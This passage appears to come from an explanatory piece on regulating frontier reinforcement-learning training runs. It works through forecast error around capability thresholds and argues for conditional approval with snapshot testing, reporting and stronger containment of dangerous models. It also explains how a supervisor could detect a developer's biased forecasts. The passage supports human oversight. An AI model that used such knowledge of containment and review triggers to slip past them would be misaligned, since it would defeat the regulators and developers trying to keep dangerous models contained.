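A model forecast to reach 45% may still pass a 50% threshold. Suppose the developer's forecasts are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The chance that the model will pass 50% is then about 31%. If reviews start only when the forecast reaches the threshold, nearly a third of models with a 45% forecast would cross it unreviewed. To keep the chance of an unreviewed crossing below 5% for any run, the regulator would have to review every run with a forecast above about 33%.

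OpenAI's existing guidelines would work better for this run than the limits Altman and Brockman propose. The guidelines apply to every frontier RL run, regardless of the forecast, while the proposed limits would let the developer begin without showing anything to anyone.

If every run needed approval, the regulator would see this case, but the decision would still be hard. About seven in ten runs with this forecast would stay below the threshold, so refusing them all would mostly stop runs that needed no extra containment. The regulator would do better to approve the run with conditions. These could require the developer to test snapshots during training, tell the regulator if a score reached 45%, and stop before 50% unless the stronger containment was ready. Without these conditions, an approved developer could still train a dangerous model in a weak sandbox.

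A supervisor that had followed the developer's earlier runs could detect a bias in its forecasts that a reviewer who saw only this run would miss. If at least eight of the developer's last ten forecasts had been too low, the supervisor would have reason to suspect a bias, because that would happen only about 5% of the time if forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low. If those ten models had scored six points above their forecasts on average, the supervisor could correct the new forecast from 45% to 51% and require the stronger containment before the run began.
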